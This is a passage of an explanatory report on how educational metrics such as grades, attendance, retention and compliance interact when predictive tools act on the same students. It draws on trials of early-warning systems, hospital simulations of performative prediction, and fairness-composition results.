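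Denning, Nesbit and colleagues also estimate that a generous grader reduces students' combined lifetime earnings by $213,872 for each year of teaching, or about $2,300 for each of roughly 92 students. This assumes that the percentage loss in the first six years lasts for a whole career. The estimates for the seventh and eighth years are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, although the data cover far fewer students by then. The early losses are therefore more trustworthy than the lifetime total.

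### Warnings that led students to take fewer exams

The evidence closest to Calder's situation comes from Germany, where a university tried to improve retention by emailing warnings to students with a high predicted probability of dropping out. *Keeping an Eye on Students* (Berens, Henao and colleagues, 2026) found that the warnings had no statistically significant effect on average.

Students who had previously been active, particularly those outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics, did respond. They registered for up to two fewer exams and got modestly better grades. Inactive students, who presumably needed help most, did not respond. Students in programmes with a fixed structure became slightly more likely to drop out, perhaps because these programmes leave less room to postpone an exam without falling behind, but that is a guess.

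Berens and colleagues interpret the drop in registrations as students adjusting their workload, which may have been sensible. A student who passes four exams is better off than one who registers for six and fails three. But a retention tool that raises grades and slows students' progress has both good and bad effects on other metrics, and their net value depends on rules that aren't built into the tool. If Dana dropped two of her four courses after a warning, her marks in the other two might improve, but she would lose her state grant.

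This result calls for some caution, because the more subgroups researchers examine, the more likely they are to find an effect in one of them by chance. The finding that an email alone did little on average is more reliable, and it is relevant to the trials of early-warning systems as a whole.

### Improving retention by removing students

An institution can use a forecast of which students will leave either to keep those students or to push them out. In January 2016, the student newspaper at Mount St. Mary's University, a Catholic university in Maryland, reported that the university's president, Simon Newman, had planned to use a survey of new students to identify those likely to leave. He wanted 20 to 25 of them to leave by late September, before the official student count used to calculate the retention rate, and expected this to raise retention by 4 to 5 percent. Staff resisted and the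 plan lapsed. Newman resigned in February 2016.

Suppose a class has 400 students and 80 will leave during the year, so retention is 80 percent. If 20 of those 80 leave before the count, 320 of the remaining 380 return and the rate rises to 84 percent, although no extra student has stayed. The rate rises even if the forecasts of who will leave are poor. If five of the 20 would otherwise have stayed, 315 of 380 return and the rate is 83 percent, so the college reports a gain of three points even though five more students have left.

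A person devised this plan and it relied on a questionnaire, so the case doesn't show how often AI tools lead to such schemes. But a retention model would produce the same list of names with less effort. Retention in this case conflicts with enrolment and with the students' interests, though the plan would look like a success to someone who checked only the retention rate.

### Compliance checks that hold students up

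Evidence on compliance consists mostly of individual cases. The clearest is Georgia State's old practice of dropping students over small debts, where a state rule created a direct conflict between compliance and retention, even without AI.

Until March 2025, Australian Catholic University used an AI tool that estimates whether a machine wrote a student's work. In October 2025, the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 percent of them related to AI. The university called the figures overstated but acknowledged dismissing about a quarter of referrals after investigation. Some students waited months with results withheld, which can delay a graduation or a job application.

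The harm to those students' progress is easy to see, but the effect on the university's metrics is unclear, since nobody has shown how many students left, failed or graduated late because of a false accusation. A case may also be dismissed for lack of proof even when the accusation is true.

American community colleges face a related problem with "ghost students", fake enrolments that criminals create to collect financial aid, and some colleges now use AI to screen for them. A missed fake takes a place in a class and some public money, while a false alarm can shut out a real student. An office that counts only the fakes it catches has little reason to count the real students it removes, and figures on those mistakes are hard to find. People with unusual records, such as older students returning after a long break, would probably be the most likely to be removed by mistake, but this too needs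 evidence.

### A message system that improved several metrics

The best evidence against a conflict between these metrics comes from a randomized trial in West Virginia, reported in *Leveraging Parents through Low-Cost Technology* (Bergman and Chan, 2021). The trial included 1,137 students in 22 middle and high schools during the 2015–16 school year. An automated system read teachers' online gradebooks and texted parents about missing assignments on Mondays, missed classes on Wednesdays, and any course average below 70 percent on the last Friday of the month. The system used fixed cut-offs and made no predictions. It sent 32,472 messages that year for about $63.

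Course failures fell by 27 percent, from an average of about one per student. Students attended 12 percent more classes, and the share who stayed in the district rose by 1.5 percentage points. Because the attendance measure counts classes attended, a small part of that increase came from students who would otherwise have left. The gains came mainly from high school students and those with below-average grades, while middle school students showed no significant improvement.

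It is less clear whether the students learned more. Their state test scores did not change, but those tests had no consequences for students. Students spent about 100 minutes less on them than the test provider expected. Scores on in-class tests rose by 0.10 standard deviations. Lenient marking is unlikely to explain the rise, because teachers did not know which students were in the treatment group.

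Only about a tenth of the households that Bergman and Chan tried to recruit took part in the trial, and those parents may have been unusually willing to act on a text. Bergman had also previously been a paid adviser to the gradebook company. Neither point undermines the comparison within the trial, because the year groups whose parents got the messages were chosen at random.

One system sent all three kinds of alert, on a fixed timetable and from a single gradebook. The trial therefore shows that attendance, grades and retention can improve together, but not that they would if three offices had each bought a tool and texted the same parents. It is somewhat reassuring about the number of messages. Families in the treatment group received an average of 52 over the year, and only nine parents asked for them to stop, though others may have ignored them.

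The results from West Virginia and North Carolina suggest that whether two metrics conflict depends more on how an institution tries to improve them than on which metrics they are. Grades rose in both states. In West Virginia, parents learned about missing work and absences, and students attended more classes. In North Carolina, the state lowered the marks needed for each grade, and students attended slightly less. Calder's grades tool could have either effect, depending on whether it sends Dana to a tutor or suggests that she withdraw.

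| What the institution pushed | How, and where | What happened to the other metric | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | State policy: more lenient scale, North Carolina (Bowden and colleagues) | Attendance: about 1.3 more days absent a year | Conflict, small |
| Attendance | National policy: no grade after too much absence, Norway (Baker and colleagues) | Grades: higher in the groups that had been absent most | Harmony |
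| Grades | Teachers: more passes, Los Angeles and Maryland (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues) | Completion: more high school graduates, slightly fewer bachelor's degrees | Mixed |
| Retention | Predictive tool: warning emails, Germany (Berens and colleagues) | Grades and credits: some students took fewer exams and got better grades | Harmony with grades, possible conflict with credits |
| Attendance and grades | Automated tool: texts to parents, West Virginia (Bergman and Chan) | Retention: up 1.5 percentage points | Harmony |
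| Compliance | State policy: removal over unpaid balances, Georgia State | Retention: more than 1,000 students dropped each term | Conflict |
| Compliance | AI tool: detection of machine-written work, Australian Catholic University | Progress: delays for some students, total effect unmeasured | Unknown |
| Compliance | AI tools: screening for fake students, American community colleges | Enrolment: number of real students removed unclear | Unknown |

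## What happens when several tools predict and act on the same students?

Tools can interfere with one another even when their goals agree, because they read and change the same records. If the attendance tool helps Dana stay at Calder, the advising office gets the result it wants, but her staying also changes what the next version of the retention tool learns about students like her. A phone call from one office can also make another tool's score for her out of date. The evidence for these effects consists of a simulation with hospital data, mathematical theory, and field experiments on messages about money and health, none of it from a school or college.

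### How one tool's success misleads another

Suppose 100 students a year have records like Dana's, with missed classes, a failing mark and a small debt, and 41 of them would leave without help. The attendance tool flags them, the dean's office phones them, and 20 of the 41 stay. Calder's records now show that only 21 of the 100 left. When the advising office retrains its retention model on those records, the model gives students with this pattern a 21 percent risk of leaving. If advisers see only students who score above 35 percent, they will stop seeing students like Dana.

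The new score is accurate only while the dean's office keeps phoning. With the calls, about 21 percent of these students will leave, but the retention tool has no data on the calls. If the dean's office loses a member of staff and the calls stop, 41 of next year's 100 students will leave, and the retention tool will have flagged none of them.

Performative prediction is prediction that changes the outcomes it predicts because people act on it. At Calder, acting on one tool's predictions changes the outcomes another tool predicts, so the advising office could study its own tool carefully and still not find the cause.

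### The hospital simulation

The closest thing to a measurement of this problem is a simulation in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, a 2022 preprint by Vaid, Sawant and colleagues. They trained models on the records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, then simulated what would happen if doctors acted on the predictions. The figures below come from the preprint. *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the study in October 2023 as *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*. Mount Sinai's press release, *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, describes the same three scenarios in the published version.

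In the first scenario, a hospital retrains a model that predicts death after admission to intensive care. Vaid and colleagues divided the records into ten periods, trained the model on one period, simulated its use in the next, and retrained it. Whenever doctors prevented a death that the model had correctly predicted, the simulation changed the label from "died" to "survived". The team always set the threshold so that the model caught 90 percent of deaths, so a worse model mainly produced more false alarms.

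Even when doctors prevented only 5 percent of the correctly predicted deaths, one round of retraining raised the share of survivors who set off a false alarm from 56 to 73 percent. The average share across all rounds rose from 40 to 52 percent, and to 59 percent when doctors prevented half of the predicted deaths.

Success may not explain the whole decline. The simulation also assumed that doctors would neglect 1 percent of the patients the model correctly classified as safe, and that those patients would die. If one patient in ten would otherwise die, this assumption changes about as many outcome labels as preventing 5 percent of the predicted deaths.

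The second scenario most resembles what happened to Calder's retention model. In it, a hospital uses a model that predicts kidney injury and later builds a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 came within 72 hours of a kidney injury, so preventing the injury could also prevent the death. The table shows what happened to the new model as the first one became more successful.

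| Correctly predicted kidney injuries that doctors prevented | Deaths relabelled as survivals | Survivors who set off a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 37% |
| 5 percent | 18 | 42% |
| 50 percent | 185 | 46% |

A five-point increase is surprisingly large for 18 changed labels, so some of it may be chance. The standard measure of ranking, the one on which the Infinite Campus model reached 0.941, fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 at worst. A college that checked only this measure might not notice that its advisers' lists were filling up with students who didn't need help.

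In the third scenario, the hospital uses the kidney model and the mortality model on the same patients at the same time. Once doctors act on one prediction, the patient's condition changes, and the simulation treats the other model's prediction as invalid. Effective accuracy is the share of all predictions that are both valid and correct.

| Share of correct warnings that doctors acted on | Invalid kidney predictions | Invalid mortality predictions | Effective accuracy, kidney | Effective accuracy, mortality |
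|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 10 percent | 118 | 141 | 0.44 | about 0.49 |
| 75 percent | 5,841 | 6,962 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The preprint gives a total of 23,053 predictions, but the falls in accuracy make more sense if each model issued that many. In that case, about 25 percent of the kidney predictions and 30 percent of the mortality predictions would have become invalid at the highest rate.

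Acting on 7.5 times as many warnings produced about 50 times as many invalid predictions. Vaid and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, though a squared relationship also fits roughly (7.5² is about 56). Either way, the interference was negligible when doctors seldom acted on the warnings and serious when they usually did.

Several assumptions may make the results of this third scenario worse than a real hospital's. The simulated doctors act on predictions in random order, whereas real staff would usually deal with the most urgent first. The simulation also included a dummy model alongside the two real ones and let doctors act on false alarms, and Vaid and colleagues found that both choices greatly increased the disruption. Catching 90 percent of bad outcomes also produces many false alarms, which is why accuracy was below one half even before anyone acted.

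Most importantly, the simulation assumes that acting on one prediction invalidates the other, without measuring whether the patient's condition changed enough for that to happen. The assumption is plausible in intensive care, where a drug can alter blood results within hours. It is less plausible for a retention score based on past terms' credits, which will be much the same the day after a phone call. A grades tool that uses daily logins would be more likely to have this problem. Vaid and colleagues make a similar distinction between models that use volatile measurements, such as laboratory results, and models that use only coarse facts about a patient.

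They also considered several fixes, each with a drawback.

| Fix | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Tell the model which patients have already had a prediction acted on | Models relied too heavily on this fact and did worse on new patients after retraining |
| Leave those patients out of the training data | Fewer bad outcomes remain to learn from |
| Use a more flexible type of model | Doctors may be less willing to trust a model they can't inspect |
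| Limit how many models a patient is subject to | The hospital loses the use of some models |
| Make each prediction cover a shorter time | Few bad outcomes fall within the period |
| Issue all predictions again after any change in care | Collecting fresh data is expensive |

The first two fixes recovered only part of what retraining had lost. They also helped somewhat in the second scenario when the kidney model had prevented few injuries, but made no noticeable difference when it had prevented many. Both fixes require a record of which predictions staff acted on, and many institutions don't keep one.

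Akhil Vaid said in the press release that the findings apply equally outside health care. That is reasonable for the mechanism but not for the numbers. A tool changes labels only to the extent that the help it triggers works, so the problem should be worst at colleges whose tools are most successful. In education, that help often doesn't work. The German university's warning emails, for example, had no clear average effect on dropping out, so they would have left the labels largely unchanged.

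### Good tools that look bad, and bad tools that look good

Checking how often each tool's predictions come true may not catch such problems, because the results can mislead in either direction once staff act on the predictions.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, used a simulation to show how a good medical model can appear to get worse. When warnings led to treatment for an extra 16 percent of patients, the share of warnings that seemed correct was about 65 percent lower than its true value. The model was as accurate as before, but treatment had prevented the events it predicted. A hospital that took this decline as real might retrain or abandon a tool that was helping patients.

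Their correction adds back the events that the tool prevented. Suppose Calder's retention tool flags 100 of 1,000 students and 21 of those flagged leave, so the flags seem to be right 21 percent of the time. If the help that followed the flags kept 20 students, it lowered the leaving rate among all 1,000 by 2 percentage points. The correction divides those 2 points by the share of students flagged, 10 percent, to get 20 points, and adds them to the 21 percent. The flags were therefore right 41 percent of the time. To use this correction, Calder would have to know how many students the help kept, which is hard to establish without a trial.

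A second tool makes this harder. Ansari and colleagues simulated another reason for treatment, such as a new predictive model, arriving at the same time as the first tool. The uncorrected figure was then wrong even if the first tool had no effect on treatment. Their correction still worked in the simulation, but it requires a good estimate of what the treatment does and a count of everyone who received it, which at Calder would mean counting help from all four offices. The method also assumes one prediction per person, whereas many school tools update their scores daily.

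The opposite error is more worrying. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that used to give radiotherapy to all its patients with advanced cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it now treats only those a model expects to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who would have benefited. They die sooner, in line with the model's predictions, so the model scores better at ranking patients by survival.

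A college could make the same mistake by reserving scarce tutoring for students whom the grades tool expects to pass. Dana would get no tutor and fail statistics, and the tool would be credited with a correct prediction. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their result only for a simple case, with a single yes-or-no trait and an old policy of treating everyone or no one, but one counterexample is enough to show that an accurate model isn't necessarily beneficial. They also show that if a model's predicted percentages match the actual outcomes both before and after staff begin to use it, using it has not changed those outcomes.

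### When every tool keeps retraining

All of Calder's offices will retrain their tools from time to time, each on data that the other offices have helped to shape. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, provide the standard mathematical description. There are *n* players, each with a model, and player *i* sees data from a distribution

Dᵢ(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

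where x₁ to xₙ are the models of all the players. One of their examples is a group of navigation apps. Each forecasts travel times, but the actual times depend on the routes that all the apps recommend.

The process might settle in either of two ways. At a performatively stable point, each player's model is the best one for the data that all the current models produce, so retraining changes nothing. At a Nash equilibrium, no player could reduce its error by changing its own model, after accounting for how that change would alter the data.

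Suppose two Calder offices each have a tool that forecasts what share of a group of struggling students will leave. Without help, 98 percent would. Each office gives help in proportion to its own forecast, and a forecast of 100 percent brings enough help to lower the share by 20 points. So:

Share who leave = 0.98 − 0.2 × (first forecast) − 0.2 × (second forecast)

Both offices first forecast that 98 percent of the students will leave, based on years when nobody helped. The help that follows reduces the share who leave to 59 percent, so both offices retrain their tools and forecast 59. That forecast leads to less help, and 74 percent leave. The next forecasts are 74 and then 68, and both eventually settle at 70 percent, a stable point.

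It isn't a Nash equilibrium, however. A tool's error can be measured as the average squared gap between its forecast and what each student does, with leaving counted as 1 and staying as 0. A group in which 90 percent leave is easier to predict than one in which 70 percent do, because its students' outcomes differ less. A tool that took its own influence into account could therefore reduce its error by forecasting slightly too few departures, so that fewer students got help and more left.

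| Situation | Both forecasts | Share who leave | Error of each tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable point | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| Nash equilibrium | 67.5% | 71% | 0.207 |
| Most help possible | 100% | 58% | 0.420 |

Both tools are more accurate at the Nash equilibrium than at the stable point, but the students are slightly worse off. The students do best when the forecasts are least accurate. If fewer than half of the group were leaving, the incentive would reverse and the Nash equilibrium would bring slightly more help. Neither solution serves the students, because both are defined only by the tools' errors. Narang and colleagues say it is an open question how the two solutions compare with the best joint outcome, even when judged only by those errors.

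Calder's tools are more likely to end up at a stable point than at a Nash equilibrium, since ordinary retraining leads there and a tool rarely has any estimate of its own influence. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, note that a Nash equilibrium is also hard to verify, because that requires knowing how the data would respond to untried models. An institution can check a stable point by retraining and seeing whether anything changes.

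Retraining doesn't always settle, though. In Narang and colleagues' analysis, each tool has a number that is larger the more strongly its data respond to all the tools' models. The guarantee that retraining will settle holds only if the squares of these numbers add up to less than 1. If each tool's number is 0.6, the squares add up to 0.72 for two tools and 1.08 for three. A college could therefore lose the guarantee by adding a third tool no more disruptive than the first two, although its models wouldn't necessarily become unstable.

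The guarantee also requires outcomes to change smoothly as the models change, which cut-offs prevent. If only the retention tool's flags now bring help to the 100 students like Dana, a score of 41 percent puts them above the cut-off of 35, so advisers see them and only 21 leave. After retraining on that year, the score is 21, so nobody sees them and 41 leave. The next retraining returns the score to 41, and the cycle repeats indefinitely because no single score is stable.

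*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids both obstacles. It considers players that use no-regret methods, with which a player's average error over time comes close to that of the best single model it could have chosen in hindsight. Farina and Perdomo prove that if every player uses such a method, a random mixture of all the models used along the way is stable, for any number of players and however people respond to the predictions. This helps explain why ordinary methods of updating models don't usually produce runaway feedback.

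In Dana's case, the advising office can reach a stable result, in Farina and Perdomo's sense, by retraining on all past years instead of only the latest. The score then stays close to the 35 percent cut-off, and advisers see these students in about three years out of ten. On average, 35 percent leave over the long run, and no fixed score would have been more accurate. But in each of the years when advisers don't see them, about seven out of ten, 20 students leave whom the advisers could have kept.

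Farina and Perdomo note that in the worst cases, a stable solution has the largest possible prediction error, and they leave open which conditions would make stable solutions good. Their theorem should reassure a college worried about its models spiralling out of control, but it gives no reason to think that the students are getting the right help.

### Fair tools can be unfair together

Suppose Calder tests each tool for fairness by checking that it flags the same share of two groups of students, A and B. The attendance tool flags 20 percent of each group, and so does the retention tool, so both pass. But the two tools flag the same students in group A, while in group B they flag no students in common. The college therefore contacts 20 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B.

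If contact brings tutoring, group A has missed out, but if it brings a registration block, group B has reason to complain. Neither office could find the difference by testing its own tool more carefully, but anyone with both lists could find it in minutes.

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) studies such combinations in general and shows that a gap can appear even without this kind of overlap. Suppose each of two tools has a 75 percent chance of selecting any student in group B. In group A, both tools are certain to select the same half of the students and have a 50 percent chance of selecting each of the others, which also averages 75 percent. If the tools select independently, a student's chance of being selected at least once is 93.75 percent in group B but averages only 87.5 percent in group A.

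They also consider tools that compete for a single place, such as the one appointment an adviser can offer a student this week. Suppose two students need tutoring equally, so the grades tool gives each a 50 percent chance of a tutoring appointment. One owes money and has an 80 percent chance of a meeting about the debt, compared with 20 percent for the other. If debt meetings take priority, the student who owes money is left with a 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent, chance of tutoring, while the other has a 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, chance. Each tool is fair by its own standard, but the student who owes money is only a quarter as likely to get a tutor.

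Changing the priority rule does not solve the problem in general. Dwork and Ilvento prove that, apart from trivial cases, for any two tasks there are tools that are fair on their own but unfair when they compete, whatever the tie-breaking rule. They propose choosing a task at random, then running only that task's tool. With equal odds, each student above has a 25 percent chance of tutoring. However, fewer students get any appointment, an average of 50 percent instead of 75.

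Checking the combined result for broad groups may not be enough either. Dwork and Ilvento describe an employer whose job advertisements reach too few women because sellers of household goods outbid it, especially for new mothers. The employer raises its bids for all women and reaches the right share of them, but almost none of the extra women are mothers. The figures for men and women now look fair, but mothers still don't see the jobs. The employer may not be allowed to collect the data that would reveal this.

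These are mathematical results and invented cases, so they don't show how often colleges' tools combine unfairly. The combination can also be fairer than its parts, since one tool may reach students another misses. Testing a single tool for fairness therefore can't establish whether the whole system is fair.

### When one message crowds out another

Students' attention is limited, as is staff time. Two field experiments have measured how a message about one task affects another task. Neither involved education or AI.

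In *Side Effects of Nudging*, Medina (2021) tested credit card payment reminders on users of a financial management platform in Brazil. The reminders reduced late-payment fees by 14 percent but raised overdraft fees on current accounts by 9 percent. Users who had overdrawn before paid 5 percent more in total fees, while the others paid 15 percent less. In an earlier version, *Selective Attention in Consumer Finance* (2020), Medina reported that 31 percent of the users who avoided a late card payment incurred an overdraft fee instead.

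The reminders left some users worse off, although someone who looked only at late fees would have thought they helped everybody. Medina suggests that the reminder made the card bill seem more important than it was. Another possible explanation is that both payments come from the same money, so a person who pays the card bill has less left in the account. Similarly, a text about Dana's $310 debt could lead her to take an extra warehouse shift and miss another class.

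In *Does Promoting One Healthy Behavior Detract from Others?*, Trachtman (2024) chose to study two habits that don't compete for money, daily meditation and recording meals. The details come from the 2019 working paper, *Intervention Externalities due to Limited Attention*. Trachtman recruited 3,845 people through Facebook and randomly assigned them to get no messages, messages about one habit, messages about both, or payments for recording meals. The treatments lasted four weeks, and phone apps measured both habits.

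| Treatment | Meditation, compared with no treatment | Meal recording, compared with no treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Meditation messages | +8.8 points | −2.4 points |
| Meal messages | −2.8 points | +16.6 points |
| Both sets of messages | +6.6 points | +11.6 points |
| Payments for recording meals | −2.5 points | +38.1 points |

Each treatment reduced the other habit by 19 to 29 percent of its usual rate, but people who got both sets of messages still did better on both habits than people who got no messages. Two offices that texted the same students might therefore each see a smaller benefit than in their separate pilots, but still do some good.

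The payments more than doubled the effect of the meal messages on meal recording, yet meditation fell by about the same amount with or without them. If people had meditated less because recording meals tired them out, the payments should have reduced meditation further. Trachtman concludes that a prompt mainly diverts attention from other things, whether or not people act on it. A weak messaging tool could therefore harm other metrics as much as a strong one. Trachtman estimates that if reaching many people with a weak prompt and reaching fewer with a strong one looked equally cost-effective, the weak prompt would cost 28 percent more once the damage to the other habit was included.

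Meditation among volunteers differs greatly from college attendance, and such spillovers don't always occur. *Does Saving Cause Borrowing?* (Medina and Pagel, 2023) studied an experiment with 3.1 million bank customers that used text messages to encourage saving. The most responsive customers increased their savings by 5.1 percent and spent less, but their credit card debt did not change. The West Virginia texts improved several outcomes together, but a parent could often address missing work, absences and low marks at once by getting a child to attend class and hand in the work. By contrast, four offices are asking Dana to do four different things: attend more, see a tutor, meet an adviser and pay $310.

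## What have trials of early-warning systems found?

Researchers have run more trials of early-warning systems than of any other tool discussed so far. These trials also come closest to a real test of working on several metrics at once. A single system combines attendance, behaviour and course results, and researchers usually record several outcomes, so they might notice if improving one metric makes another worse.

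Every trial compares one system, or one way of responding to its flags, with another approach or with what the institutions were already doing. The trials therefore cannot show whether separate tools do harm or whether coordinating them helps. A system may succeed for reasons other than joining the data, and when one fails, separate tools might have done no better. None of the trials below measured compliance.

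### Fewer absences but no more credits

Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, reported a trial in 73 high schools in three Midwestern states. They randomly chose 37 schools to adopt an early-warning system in 2014/15, while the other 36 carried on as before. The trial covered 37,671 students in their first or second year of high school. The table gives the results after one year.

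| Outcome | Schools with the system | Control schools | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronically absent | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% | Yes |
| Grade average of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% | No |
| Mean grade average | 2.98 | 2.87 | Yes |
| Suspended at least once | 9% | 9% | No |
| Too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% | No |

No metric got worse as another improved, so the metrics did not conflict here. Oddly, fewer students failed a course, but just as many fell short of credits. One guess is that the system mostly helped students who would have had enough credits even after failing one course.

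It is also unclear how the system had any effect, because almost every school implemented it poorly. *Effects of an early warning system on student absence and completion* (2022), a report on a later Norwegian trial, reports that only two of the 37 schools reached a moderate standard of implementation and that eight gave up during the first year. Schools with the system were more likely than control schools to have a team responsible for students at risk, but they did not review data more often or offer more help or different kinds of help.

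*An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention* (Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues, 2019) tested a similar approach in 41 high schools in one state. Each treatment school got a half-time staff member to run a team that monitored ninth graders and arranged help. The researchers had chosen two main outcomes in advance, the attendance rate and the share of course credits earned, and neither clearly improved. Chronic absence, a secondary outcome, did fall.

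Chronic absence can fall without much change in average attendance. If 4 students in every 100 miss 17 days instead of 19 in a 180-day year, the chronic absence rate drops by four percentage points, but average attendance rises by only 0.08 days. This is the Goodhart problem of improving a metric by helping students who are close to its threshold. The same result could also reflect larger gains, because ten extra days for each of those four students would add only 0.4 days to the average. Mac Iver and colleagues suspected that the control schools were already doing much the same as the treatment schools, which would make any benefit harder to detect.

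The Norwegian trial found no clear benefit. It included 7,677 first-year students in all 42 upper secondary schools in four counties, and no school withdrew. In the 20 schools with the system, software identified students at risk from their grades and absences, teachers interviewed them, and staff decided together what help to offer. After two school years, the system had no significant effect on absence, completion or grades, and there was no sign of a stronger effect among students who had been at risk when they arrived.

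The system started in autumn 2016, just as Norway introduced the national absence rule that Baker and colleagues found had cut absence by more than a fifth. The rule covered both groups of schools, so the comparison was still fair, but it may have left less absence for the system to prevent.

### Does it help to know who is at risk?

A trial in Guatemala separated the list of students at risk from the rest of the programme. Nearly 40 percent of sixth graders there leave school before completing ninth grade. Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman (2021), in *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention*, a World Bank paper, describe an experiment in about 4,000 primary schools, which they divided at random into four groups:

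- Principals and sixth-grade teachers got half a day of training, a short manual on preventing dropout and a letter from the education minister.
- Staff got all of that and a list of students whom a model predicted were likely to drop out.
- Staff got the training, the list and small reminders to keep dropout in mind.
- Staff got nothing.

Across the three groups that got help, dropout between primary and lower secondary school fell by 1.3 percentage points, from roughly 36 percent. The reduction ranged from 1.1 to 1.5 points, and the researchers could not detect a difference between the groups. They concluded that the training was probably responsible, so the list probably added little or nothing. The programme cost less than $3 per student, so even this small effect was good value.

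This is surprising, because school staff had previously flagged fewer than 5 percent of the students who went on to drop out at this stage. But each flag had created several administrative tasks for whoever raised it, so staff had a reason not to report students they were worried about. They may already have known what was on the list. The list could still have had a small effect that the trial did not detect, especially since some schools did not take part as planned and some control schools learned about the programme.

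In Wisconsin, the predictions were accurate, but their benefit was uncertain. The state's Dropout Early Warning System predicts how likely students in grades 5 to 8 are to graduate from high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the system using nearly a decade of data on more than 200,000 students. About 97 percent of students rated low-risk graduated on time, as did 70 percent of those rated high-risk.

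Comparing flagged students with everyone else cannot show whether a flag helped, because the flagged students were already in more trouble. Perdomo and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares students just above and just below a cut-off. At Calder, advisers see students who score above 35 percent. A student at 34.9 percent is practically identical to one at 35.1 percent, but only the second gets an appointment. If retention jumps right at the cut-off, the appointment is the likely cause.

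Using this method, they estimated that putting a student in a higher-risk category raised the chance of graduating on time by 5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 12. A benefit is more likely than not, but the data are consistent with no effect or slight harm. The result was still inconclusive when they looked only at schools that actively used the system. The design provides little evidence about students far from the cut-off, including those at greatest risk. Because students on both sides of the cut-off attended schools with access to the system, it measures the effect of the risk category, not of having the system.

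Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could have targeted help just as well by using facts about schools and districts, such as their size, budgets and average family income, instead of individual scores. Wisconsin's districts differ so much that these facts predict dropout well, and five schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Among students at similar schools, test scores and other individual data improve the predictions only a little.

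The rest of the argument assumes that help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. Suppose it raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points. Helping 1,000 students with a 70 percent chance then produces 50 extra graduates, and so does helping 1,000 students with an 80 percent chance. Only students above 95 percent benefit less, because they cannot gain the full 5 points. A targeting method therefore only has to avoid students who are almost certain to graduate, and school-level data is enough for that.

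Individual data may matter more if help doesn't work equally well for everyone. A mathematics tutor won't help a student who is leaving because of a family illness, for instance, and a school's average income doesn't show which student needs which kind of help. Perdomo and colleagues also warn against applying their conclusion to places with very different populations, such as New York City. Their conclusion would be of little use to Calder, which has to choose among students at a single college.

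But even an accurate individual score can mislead when help benefits some students more than others. Suppose that 60 of the 100 Calder students with the highest scores would leave without help. Advisers could keep only 3 of them, because most have problems no adviser can solve. Of the next 100 students, 40 would leave without help, but advisers could keep 10. If Calder went by the scores, it would still send advisers to the top 100, even if the scores were perfectly accurate. To choose better, it would need to know how much its help changes each group's chances of staying, and it can't learn that from a record of who left.

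Some evidence suggests that early-warning systems do not benefit all students equally. CEEP's *Early Warning for Whom?* (2024), a policy brief from Indiana University, summarizes Yusuf Canbolat's regression discontinuity study of a large urban district in the American Southeast. The district's system cut chronic absence among better-off students by 1.3 percentage points, or 22 percent, but had no significant effect among disadvantaged students. The brief suggests that poorer students face more obstacles that a school cannot easily remove, such as ill health and lack of transport. The study covers only one district in two school years during the pandemic, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

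### Eleven universities, one success

The largest college trial, reported in *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023), tested alerts as part of a broader advising programme for students who came from low-income families or whose parents had not graduated from college. It randomly assigned 10,946 students at 11 American public universities to the usual advising or to the usual advising plus a dedicated adviser. Most of these advisers started with 150 students or fewer. They made regular degree plans, received alerts when students ran into trouble and contacted those students themselves.

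The programme began in 2016 and ran for three years at ten of the universities and for six years at Georgia State. The evaluators analysed 10,037 students after excluding those who were ineligible, had opted out or had died. The table shows the results after six years for all the universities combined and for the two that individually had a statistically significant result.

| Universities | Earned a degree: programme | Earned a degree: control | Earned a degree or still enrolled: programme | Earned a degree or still enrolled: control |
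|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 70% | 70% | 76% | 77% |
| Georgia State | 68% | 61% | 77% | 72% |
| University of California, Riverside | 77% | 78% | 80% | 85% |

The lack of an overall effect is probably not due to a badly run trial. Arnold Ventures, which helped fund the study, judged that it was well conducted, with similar groups at the start and few students lost from the study.

Georgia State's higher graduation rate is harder to interpret because it could be due to chance. Rossman and colleagues tested two outcomes at each of 11 universities and counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 10 percent of the time. In 22 tests, chance alone would produce about two such results on average. The two they found were the gain in degrees at Georgia State and the loss in enrolment at Riverside.

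Still, there are good reasons to think the gain at Georgia State was real. The university had developed the programme, ran it for twice as long as the others, and had already seen better grades and more credits after four years. The gain came almost entirely from Black students, 70 percent of whom graduated with the programme and 55 percent without it. They averaged 23.3 interactions with advisers over four years, compared with 21.2 for other students. Rossman and colleagues suggest this may partly explain the result, but two extra interactions seem too few to account for a gap of 15 percentage points.

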